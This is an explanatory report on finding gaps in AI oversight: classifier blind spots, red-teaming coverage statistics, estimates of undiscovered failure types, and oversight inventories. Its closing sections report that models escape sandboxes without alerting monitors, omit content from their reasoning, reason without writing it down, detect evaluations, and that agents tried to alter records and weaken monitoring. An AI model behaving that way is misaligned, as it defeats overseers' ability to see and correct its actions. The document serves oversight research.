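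Sangfor uses a separate embedding model, which may capture differences that the classifier's own representation misses. But like other measures of unfamiliarity, the score can't identify familiar cases that the classifier misjudges. Ming and colleagues say that, in practice, it is mainly customers who reveal kinds of harm that the classifier never trained on. A bank, for instance, noticed that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling.

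*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool in which a model summarises each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the tool identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

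To look for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the researchers had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they seemed. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two broadly agreed, but the exceptions were more useful:

- The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material.
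- They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.
- They wrongly flagged advice on CVs, some programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

The 60% and 31% don't measure recall, because some conversations in those clusters may have been acceptable. The researchers also treated the Claude model's rating as correct, so harm that both the model and the classifiers missed would not stand out.

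Clio also found harmful activity spread across many accounts, which were asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, analysts see only descriptions and totals, and the system drops clusters that fall below a minimum number of users. For safety work, Anthropic removed that minimum and let a small number of authorised staff read conversations in suspicious clusters. The clustering itself needed no human readers, but staff sometimes had to read conversations to confirm a problem.

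In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the aggregated results. They studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, not where its classifiers fail. The pilot helps with finding blind spots mainly through what it showed about the method's reliability.

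The researchers write questions that Claude answers about every conversation. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it suspected faulty wording.

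Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Cluster descriptions tend to exaggerate safety problems, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories rather than clusters to measure how common a harm is. A lab could use clusters to suggest a weak region and a separate labelled sample to measure it.

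The pilot also included no conversations from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Before sharing the results, Anthropic altered or removed the clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of each study. Withholding them from publication is sensible, but they probably contain the most information about blind spots.

### What clustering leaves off the map

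A map of misses has the same gaps as the method that found them. Clustering can also separate cases only by differences that the vectors encode. An embedding model that mainly captures topic might put an agent that deletes files with permission next to one that deletes them without it. The misses would then be spread among similar but harmless cases, and no cluster would stand out. All four tools that Plumb and colleagues tested were worse at finding blind spots that depended on where a shape appeared in the image.

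No single representation of the data is reliably best for grouping misses into weak regions. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that general-purpose embeddings usually worked better than the classifier's own representation, but the advantage was much smaller when the classifier had learned a misleading shortcut. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, the performance of tools that used the classifier's own representation depended less on which features defined the blind spot.

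A lab can also adjust the vectors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average vector for each type of object, so that images cluster by their surroundings instead of by the object. A lab could subtract the average for each subject to bring out differences in language or style. It can also try several representations and pool the candidates. But every extra search produces more clusters that look bad by chance, so the lab then needs a stricter threshold or more fresh cases.

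Rare harm is even harder to find by clustering. Sangfor's system would not escalate a cluster of 29 dangerous conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future outside studies, which will protect privacy better but hide more small groups. A lab has to write its own test cases for regions that have had no traffic, because there is nothing to cluster.

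## How much of the space has red-teaming covered?

Red-teaming, by people or AI models, can supply test cases for parts of the space that have had no traffic. If the tested system includes the lab's classifiers and monitors, every successful attack is also a case they missed.

Labs often summarise red-teaming by the number of attempts or the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed). Neither figure shows how much of the input space the testers explored. A team can make 10,000 attempts by varying one idea, and its success rate may be high because it keeps using what works.

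*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for AI agents. One version of the system only built on its existing attacks and succeeded 45.5% of the time. Another version only explored and succeeded 40.0% of the time, but it found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 24 for the first. A lab that chose between them by success rate would have picked the version that found far fewer vulnerabilities.

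Success rates can also exaggerate the effect of a repair. *ASPIRE* tested three defences. The one that lowered the success rate most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

### When two success rates can be compared

A success rate is hard to interpret even as a measure of how easily a system breaks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They compare the mistake to calling a new medical treatment better because more patients were alive two years after it than three years after the old one.

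Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately. To meet these conditions, testers have to state what counts as a success, which harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

The number of tries alone can greatly change the result. If an attack works 2% of the time, an attacker with 50 independent tries has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). One team could report 2% and another 64% for the same attack on the same system.

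Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found large differences of this kind in real models. They put 313 harmful questions to several small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when each gave only its most likely answer, with both answering 1.6% of the questions harmfully. But when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%.

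The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is another source of error. It is often an AI model with its own blind spots. If it misses half of one system's harmful answers because of their style, but none of another's, the first system will appear to give half as many harmful answers as it does.

A lab can still learn something from success rates by running the same attacks, with the same judge and number of tries, before and after a change. But attacks that testers developed against the old version will often work less well on the new one, so the lab should also let testers adapt to the new version.

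### Counting combinations

Test coverage, which compares the tests with a stated list, addresses the question of breadth more directly. For red-teaming, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a version that counts successes:

**coverage = threat categories with at least one failure found / all threat categories**

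Their automated method found 47 failures in one model. Its coverage was 100% because it found at least one failure in each of the six categories on their list, so six failures, one per category, would have given the same figure.

A finer list makes the measure more demanding. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep instructions, memories and skills in files between tasks. They crossed 9 categories of harm with 12 attack strategies to get 108 combinations. They tested whether outside content could corrupt an agent's files and, in a separate setting, whether files that were already corrupt led the agent to do harm.

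Without guidance, the model that generated the attacks tended to repeat a few familiar combinations, so the researchers regularly gave it summaries of the combinations it had underused. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system covered more than 95 of the 108 combinations when the files were already corrupt, and more than 65 when it had to corrupt the files itself.

An empty cell in such a grid can mean either that attacks failed or that none were tried, because a combination counts as reached only when an attack succeeds. After 1,500 generated attacks, 46.1% had succeeded with corrupt files and 20.1% without them. The lower coverage without corrupt files may therefore reflect the agent's resistance more than a narrow search. To find out, a lab has to record the attempts in each cell as well as the successes. If it spread 1,500 attempts evenly over 108 cells, each would receive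 about 14. If all 14 attempts in a cell failed, the lab could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 19%.

A search free to choose its methods may also neglect the most effective ones. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to one family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that family too, but evidently did not use it enough.

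Some failures occur only when several factors coincide, like the invented classifier's weakness on chemistry questions in Swahili. Software testers have a measure for this called t-way coverage. It is the share of all possible combinations of values, for every set of t factors, that appear in at least one test. *AutoRedClaw* has four main factors: 9 harms, 12 strategies, 2 settings and 5 types of file. The number of combinations to cover depends on t:

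| Factors combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests that can cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 265 | 108 |
| 3 | 966 | 540 |
| 4 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

One test covers six pairs of factor values, so 108 well-chosen tests can cover all 265 pairs. This saves a lot of work if most failures depend on only two factors, but those 108 tests would include only a tenth of the four-factor combinations.

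The same set of tests can therefore look thorough or sparse. The researchers turned their successful attacks into a fixed benchmark of 330 cases, which covers every harm, every strategy and 100 of the 108 pairs of harm and strategy. But only 300 of the cases involve the agent's stored files, and those 300 can cover at most 28% of the 1,080 four-factor combinations.

*ASPIRE* counts combinations of attack consequence, method and environment, and found up to 96 distinct ones. We can't tell what share of the space that covers without knowing how many combinations are possible.

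Attackers can also combine methods. Damianakis and Psounis organise attacks with a published taxonomy of 34 techniques, and against one model their system found a successful attack for more than 90% of them. But it tried one technique at a time, while the typical published attack combines three, and there are 5,984 ways to choose three from 34.

Even a full grid covers only the categories someone thought to list. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the usual benchmarks for testing agents against planted instructions include only two to four of the taxonomy's six classes. Someone who used a benchmark's own categories as the list would have found no gap. Similarly, Anthropic's tests had never included the kind of situation behind its July incidents, so calculating coverage from its list of tests could not have revealed the omission.

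### Measuring spread without a list

A lab can measure coverage without fixed categories by turning its tests and live conversations into vectors, as in the clustering methods described earlier. For example, it could take a sample of live conversations and calculate what share have at least one test within a chosen distance. If 92% do, the lab can read the other 8% to look for gaps in its tests that nobody has named.

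The result depends heavily on the chosen distance, since a large enough distance always gives 100%. Damianakis and Psounis add that superficial edits can inflate vector-based measures of diversity. Rewording an attack may move its vector a long way without adding a new idea. They report that Google therefore rewards its own red-teaming system for finding new techniques rather than new wordings. Comparing tests with live traffic also gives no information about uses that have not begun.

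*ASPIRE* measures how evenly its successes are spread over attack methods. The score is 0 if they all use one method and 1 if they use every method equally. It was between 0.76 and 0.79, which is good evidence that the system did not depend on one method. But again, the score only measures the spread across a given list of methods.

### Estimating what testers have not found

Coverage compares what testers have found with a list. A statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War needs no list. It uses the number of types that testers have found exactly once:

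**chance that the next find is of a new type ≈ types found exactly once / all finds**

If a team has 500 finds and 15 of them are the only examples of their type, the chance that the next find is of a new type is about 15/500, or 3%. If a randomly chosen one of the 500 had come last, it would have been of a new type only if no other find shared its type, which is true of 15 of the 500. If every find is an independent draw from the same source, the 501st has almost the same chance of being new.

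The 3% is a share of successful attempts, so if one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about 0.3%. The estimate also doesn't show how many types remain, since the whole 3% could come from one missing type or from a thousand rarer ones.

With only 500 finds, the estimate is less certain than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee on its error, where N is the number of finds and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong:

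**error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)**

At 95% confidence, the error is at most 23 percentage points for 500 finds, so the true chance could be as high as 26%. For 50,000 finds, the error is at most 2.3 points. These limits have to hold in the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

A bigger problem is deciding what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate types inflates the estimate. If the team counted every wording separately, all 500 finds could be unique, which would make the estimate 100%. If it used only nine broad categories of harm and had found each many times, the estimate would be zero. A sensible rule is to treat two failures as the same type if one repair would prevent both. The lab should choose the rule before it sees the result.

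A type that testers have found only once is also poorly tested. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate how often a system will meet cases of types that have appeared too rarely to show how reliably it handles them. That estimate is closer to what a lab needs to know about an overseer, because one seeded case of each type is not enough to measure the overseer's recall.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these estimates to fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make a program fail. He treated each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as a sighting. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that if fuzzing has exposed no error, the estimate puts an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, since an error would count as a new kind of behaviour.

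### Deciding when to stop

A lab would like to keep testing until the estimate is low enough. But if it checks after every test and stops at the first low value, it may just have stopped at a lucky moment. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary bet. In simplified form, a tester who wants to know whether the chance of a new type of failure has dropped below 10% does the following:

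1. Start with one unit of money.
2. After each test session with no new type of failure, multiply the money by 1.05.
3. After each session with a new type, multiply it by 0.55.
4. Stop when the money reaches 20.

If the true chance is 10%, the money stays level on average (0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1), and if the chance is higher, the money tends to shrink. In either case, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check as often as they like, stop when the money reaches 20, and have 95% confidence that the true chance is below 10%. If no new failures appear, the money reaches 20 after 62 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that a run of new failures early on does less damage.

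The researchers tried the full method on records of real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 types. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new type was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, since the chance was only about 15% before testing began. Using a cheaper AI model to label most of the failures cut the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

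Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. A lab could certify a very low chance of unseen failures and still face an extremely rare, catastrophic one.

### Why the estimates don't transfer to a different adversary

A Good-Turing estimate applies to the next find by the same testers. Suppose all 500 finds came from English speakers who attack with a single message. Then 3% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that their 501st find will be a new type. For an attacker who writes in Swahili and spreads a request over several weeks, the chance of finding a new type could be 3% or 90%, and the lab couldn't tell which from the 500 finds.

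The betting method can allow for a difference between tests and real use, but only if the lab knows how much more common each kind of task is in real use than in tests, and that ratio has an upper limit. This works when the lab has deliberately tested some subjects more than others, but not for an unknown attacker, because no finite ratio can correct for inputs that the testers would never have produced.

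Adaptive search can make the estimate too low or too high, even when the testers stay the same. Suppose a team has 50 separate ideas, each of which reveals a new type of failure, and follows each with nine variations that reveal the same type. None of its 500 finds is the only one of its type, so the estimated chance of a new type is zero, even though every new idea so far has revealed one. Conversely, if a system that avoids its earlier finds filled each of *AutoRedClaw*'s 108 cells exactly once, the estimate would be 100%, although the grid would have no new types left.

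A lab can avoid both errors by keeping two sets of tests. It can use adaptive search to find as many failures as possible, and calculate the estimate only from a separate random sample drawn from a fixed source.

### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

Some failures are so rare that a test will probably contain no example, even if its inputs match real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts these failures from near misses. It estimates the chance that a query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. For one specific harmful sentence, a developer can calculate this chance, however small, from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

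They then convert each chance p into a score:

**score = −log(−log p)**

They found that when they plotted the highest scores against how rare such queries were, on a logarithmic scale, the points often lay close to a straight line. The method fits a line through the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer queries. In this invented example, a lab has tested 1,000 queries:

| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
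|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% or more | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% or more | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% or more | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% or more | Forecast |

The logarithm of the chance shrinks by a third with each row, so the lab can expect to receive a query with a serious chance of causing harm, even though its test produced no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, among other things. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The researchers did not study attackers who adapt, or real use that differs from the test.

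Two later tests had different results. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, then used 30% of the resulting queries to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this test was much easier than forecasting for a hundred times as many queries. The second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and because the split was random, both groups must have contained rewordings of many of the same questions.

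Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat and forecast the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They explain that the line can bend, or the test can miss a rare kind of input altogether. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in real use will include about 100. If those prompts work for a different reason from the others, the near misses in the test contain no information about them.

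Forecasting therefore seems useful for failures that are extreme versions of something the lab has tested, but unreliable for the unfamiliar kinds that make up many blind spots. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that forecasts become more accurate. This reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of at least 14 in two artificial settings and about 3 on the toxic prompts, but they tested it only on kinds of task included in the training.

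### When testers find nothing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release, partly because models have become better at telling tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a random sample of realistic inputs can give the wrong answer, and more testing of the same kind won't correct it.

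The report also describes how, in 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. I think this is the right way to treat a lack of findings. A clean result should reassure a lab only to the extent that the tests would have found a problem if one existed.

An independent team can check the lab's estimate. Suppose the lab's testers estimate a 3% chance that their next find will be of a new type, and an outside team then makes 100 finds, 40 of which are of types the lab has never seen. The difference between 3% and 40% shows how much the estimate depended on who was testing. If only three of the 100 finds were of new types, that would be reassuring, but less so if the outsiders had used the same tools and published lists of attacks as the lab. The lab can also use the overlap between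 the teams' finds to make a capture-recapture estimate, with the weaknesses described earlier.

The outsiders should therefore start before they see the lab's categories and be free to adapt their attacks to its defences. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. Once attackers adapted to each defence, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

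In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Bounties can attract people with languages, skills and ideas that a lab wouldn't think to hire for. But the lab usually receives reports only of successful attacks. If it gets no reports about chemistry questions in Swahili, the system may have resisted every attack, or nobody may have tried one. People also look for whatever pays best for the least effort, as Attenberg and colleagues found when they paid people to find a classifier's mistakes. A lab could pay more for new types of failure and offer a small fee for records of unsuccessful attempts. Without such records, a bounty can't show that the lab's list is complete, even though it can reveal gaps.

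A lab can also hold back a whole family of attacks while it develops an overseer, use that family only for the final test, and repeat this with each family in turn. The results show how well the overseer handles attacks it was not prepared for, which a test on familiar attacks can't show. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers gave a model extra training on automatically generated attacks, most of which followed two patterns. This training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

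This method still depends on the lab's list, because someone has to know about a family of attacks to hold it back. The results will also be too optimistic if the family closely resembles one that remains in training. If the overseer is a language model, its original training data may have included descriptions of a published family, so keeping that family out of later training would not make it unseen.

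## What would an honest inventory contain, and how would it stay true?

An oversight inventory is a maintained record of what a lab does and doesn't oversee, and how well its oversight works. The methods in earlier sections supply the contents. Reconciliation finds routes without a monitor, seeded tests and audits measure recall, and red-teaming suggests where oversight may be weak. Different teams usually do this work, and a team that measures a classifier's recall has no particular reason to ask which routes the classifier never runs on. An inventory puts the results side by side so that people notice what is missing.

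### Starting from what runs

The quickest inventory to build, a list of the lab's monitors and what each one covers, would omit any activity that no monitor covers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is organised roughly this way. Its appendix on internal monitoring describes the company's offline monitors, then its blocking measures, then some important limitations, so an activity without an overseer appears there only if someone thought to mention it.

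The better starting point is a list of everything that runs:

1. List every model the lab operates, including unreleased versions, and every route to it. Take the list from records that exist for other reasons, such as bills, computing time and contracts with vendors.
2. Match each route to its overseers, as in the reconciliation described earlier.
3. Split a route into regions wherever the overseers, their recall or the possible harm differ.
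4. Fill in an entry for each region, leaving a field blank if nobody knows the answer.
5. Add an entry for activity that matches no route on the list.

Financial auditors have long started from different records depending on what they are checking. To check that a company's recorded sales really happened, an auditor picks sales from the ledger and looks for the delivery documents. To check that the ledger is complete, the auditor starts with the delivery documents and looks for the sales in the ledger, because picking entries from the ledger would never reveal a missing one.

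Unrecorded debts are harder to find, because a company has little reason to volunteer them. Auditors therefore look at payments made in the weeks after year-end and check whether each one settled a debt that belonged in the previous year's accounts. Similarly, for every incident, outside tip or newly discovered route, a lab can check whether last quarter's inventory had an entry for the activity involved. Anthropic's human-feedback platforms would have failed this check.

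The test works only on what the accounts include. Enron, an American energy company, kept large debts in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses, so those debts didn't appear on its own balance sheet until it restated its accounts in 2001. A lab could innocently make a similar mistake by leaving tests of its models out of the inventory because an outside organisation runs them.

An inventory should report monitoring coverage as an average over the whole period, because a lab that reports it for a single day could pick a good one. Lehman Brothers took advantage of single-day reporting in 2008, when the bank used transactions called Repo 105 to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before each reporting date and brought it back days later.

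### What each entry records

An entry lists the region, its overseers, and the monitoring coverage with its denominator. It gives the overseers' recall with a 95% interval, the date of the test, and the version of the model they were judging. It also includes the worst harm a miss could plausibly cause, who is responsible for the region, and what would close the gap.

Each region is in one of four states:

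- Measured: an overseer examines the activity, and a current test shows its recall.
- Watched but unmeasured: an overseer examines the activity, but no current test shows how often it catches bad cases.
- Unwatched: the lab knows that no overseer examines the activity.
- Unknown: the lab doesn't know whether anything examines the activity, or what the activity is.

An overseer counts as "measured" if the lab has tested it properly, even if its recall is only 20%. If a monitor reads only 5% of a route, the other 95% is unwatched.

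Here is the inventory of a small, invented lab whose computing records show 10 million model calls a week:

| Region | Calls a week | Overseer and coverage of those calls | Recall (95% interval) and test | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' conversations in English | 4.0 million | Blocking classifier, 100% | 94% (90% to 97%), 200 planted cases, November, current model | Measured |
| Customers' conversations in other languages | 2.0 million | Blocking classifier, 100% | 72% (63% to 80%), 100 planted cases, November, current model | Measured |
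| Staff's coding agents | 2.0 million | Offline monitor, 100% | None for the current model; 82% in June for the previous one | Watched but unmeasured |
| Training runs | 1.0 million | None | None | Unwatched |
| Tests by outside organisations | 0.2 million | The lab hasn't asked | None | Unknown |
| Calls that match no listed route | 0.8 million, probably from two or more routes | Unknown | None | Unknown |

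The remaining fields are for deciding what to do next:

| Region | Worst plausible harm | Owner | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' conversations in English | Help with a biological weapon | Head of safeguards | Subtler planted cases |
| Customers' conversations in other languages | Help with a biological weapon | Head of safeguards | A separate test for each major language |
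| Staff's coding agents | Sabotage of security software | Head of internal security | The June test, repeated on the current model |
| Training runs | A model that learns to cheat and later does so in use | Head of training | A monitor on a random sample of runs |
| Tests by outside organisations | An attack on somebody's real systems | Head of evaluations | Copies of the logs, and a named person to read them |
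| Calls that match no listed route | The worst harm elsewhere in this table | Head of infrastructure | Sorting the calls by user and by the account that pays |

The lab should split the second region by language once it has enough planted cases in each one to get a useful interval.

The "two or more" routes in the last entry come from a simple calculation. Suppose the lab found three unlisted routes over the past year, and each had been running for eight months on average before anyone noticed it. If new ones appear as fast as the lab finds old ones, then:

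**unlisted routes at any moment = routes found per year × average years before discovery = 3 × 8/12 = 2**

This result, known as Little's law, also gives the average number of people in a queue from how often they arrive and how long they wait. The estimate of missing routes counts only those that someone eventually finds, so 2 is a rough minimum. For missing kinds of failure on a known route, the lab would need the red-teaming estimates from the previous section.

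### What a single percentage would hide

A manager might want one number from this inventory. Overseers examine 8 million of the 10 million calls, so the lab could truthfully say it oversees 80% of its activity. That figure would rise to 89% (8 out of 9 million) if the lab left out the calls it knows nothing about, and fall to 60% if it counted only regions with a current test.

The share of bad cases that the lab would flag can't be read directly from these figures, because it depends on where the bad cases occur. If they were spread evenly over all calls, the two measured regions would contribute 52 percentage points (0.4 × 94% + 0.2 × 72%). The coding agents could add 0 to 20 points and the unknown calls 0 to 10, so the lab would flag between 52% and 82% of bad cases, before allowing for error in the two recall figures. If all the bad cases were in training runs, the lab would flag none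 of them.

A single percentage can also make a lab look worse for learning something. Suppose the head of infrastructure discovers that the 0.8 million unmatched calls come from an old research tool with no monitor. The lab's coverage of known activity then falls from 89% to 82% (8 out of 9.8 million). If the lab reports the four states separately, the same discovery moves 0.8 million calls from "unknown" to "unwatched", which is clearly progress.

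Computer security has had this problem for years with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory. Security teams often draw the catalogue as a grid and colour in each technique they have a detection rule for. Vendors advertise the share of techniques their products cover.

In 2024, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the detection rules of three commercial products and one public collection. They found that many attack techniques can't be turned into workable detection rules, so a product could reach full coverage only by defining coverage loosely. They also looked at 37 specific threats that at least two products detect, and found that products covering the same technique didn't consistently cover the same threats.

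A rule may also exist but never work. CardinalOps, a company that sells tools for managing such rules, reported in 2023 that 12% of the rules in its customers' systems were broken and would never fire, for example because the data they needed wasn't arriving. CardinalOps has an interest in finding faults, but this one is easy to check. In the inventory above, a coloured square means "watched but unmeasured" at best. A region should be marked "measured" only after someone has planted a bad case there and seen what happened to it.

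### Hazards nobody has listed

The entry for unmatched calls addresses a problem that engineers who work on automated driving also have to take seriously. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the vehicle isn't good enough for the situation. It divides situations into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Developers shrink the known hazardous area by redesigning the system and testing it on those situations. They also have to argue that the unknown hazardous area is acceptably small, using evidence such as long drives in varied traffic.

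The standard's areas differ from the inventory's states, because a region can be known, hazardous and unwatched at once. A lab can still borrow the standard's requirement to make an argument about what isn't on its list.

An accident in 2018, before the standard existed, shows how ordinary an "unknown" situation can be. A test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software's design didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The system detected her several seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. Any driver could have told the developers that people cross this way. Plenty of people at Anthropic likewise knew about the contractors' platforms that its risk assessment left out. A lab can therefore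 shorten its list of unknowns with little effort by showing the inventory to staff in other departments and asking what is missing.

Evidence about the remaining unknowns takes a lot of testing to gather. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. This is the rule of three again, because 3 / 275 million is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in the United States. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same for all those miles. If the developer updates the software halfway, the earlier miles are evidence about the old version.

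### Why entries expire

An AI lab changes its systems far more often than most carmakers do. A new model may misbehave in ways that the old test cases don't resemble. A new tool lets an agent cause harm that no planted case covers. Traffic changes too, so a classifier tested mainly on English may suddenly receive much more Swahili. Training can also change what a monitor can read, even when the monitor, tools and traffic stay the same.

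Some inventory entries go out of date faster than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares checks at three levels. Checks on a model's behaviour, including how reliably classifiers block harmful outputs, go out of date fastest. Checks on surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, last longer, and checks on who can make which decisions last longest. The paper also cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, about three new models would come out between annual tests of a monitor. The ranking is based on the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, but it suggests that a lab should set its recall figures to expire much sooner than its list of owners.

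The best evidence on how fast recall figures become outdated comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In May, AISI predicted that current oversight was likely to erode, and it has since measured some of the change. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as "the degree to which we can tell what an AI system is doing". *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which AISI published on 2 December, finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

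Two of the measurements, as the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives them, show large changes:

| Measurement | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model codenamed DERWENT) |

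The first measurement matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. If a model has to write out its working to plan something harmful, the plan will probably appear in the transcript. A model that can silently do reasoning that would take a student 40 minutes can plan more without leaving a trace, at least on problems like these.

An outside estimate supports the size of the jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a wider range of tasks and found that, without written reasoning, it can probably complete tasks 15 to 40 minutes long half the time. The possible range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers' earlier trend, fitted to models released up to April 2026, had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.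 A lab that scheduled its next test by that trend would have tested far too late.

The second measurement comes from AISI, which tested whether models could escape a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. The 45% is for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, in the weakest sandbox. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45).

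The 45% also doesn't measure the monitor's recall. An attempt counts as a success only if the model escapes and avoids an alarm, so the rise could come partly from models getting better at escaping. The other 55% probably includes some attempts that failed without triggering an alarm. 凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A lab could reasonably conclude that a monitor that reads only actions needs a new test for each new model, but it shouldn't list the 45% in its inventory as a miss rate.

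AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is reading it. A recall figure may therefore depend on what the model believed during the test, so the entry should record what the lab told the model.

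The developers' reports agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter their records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

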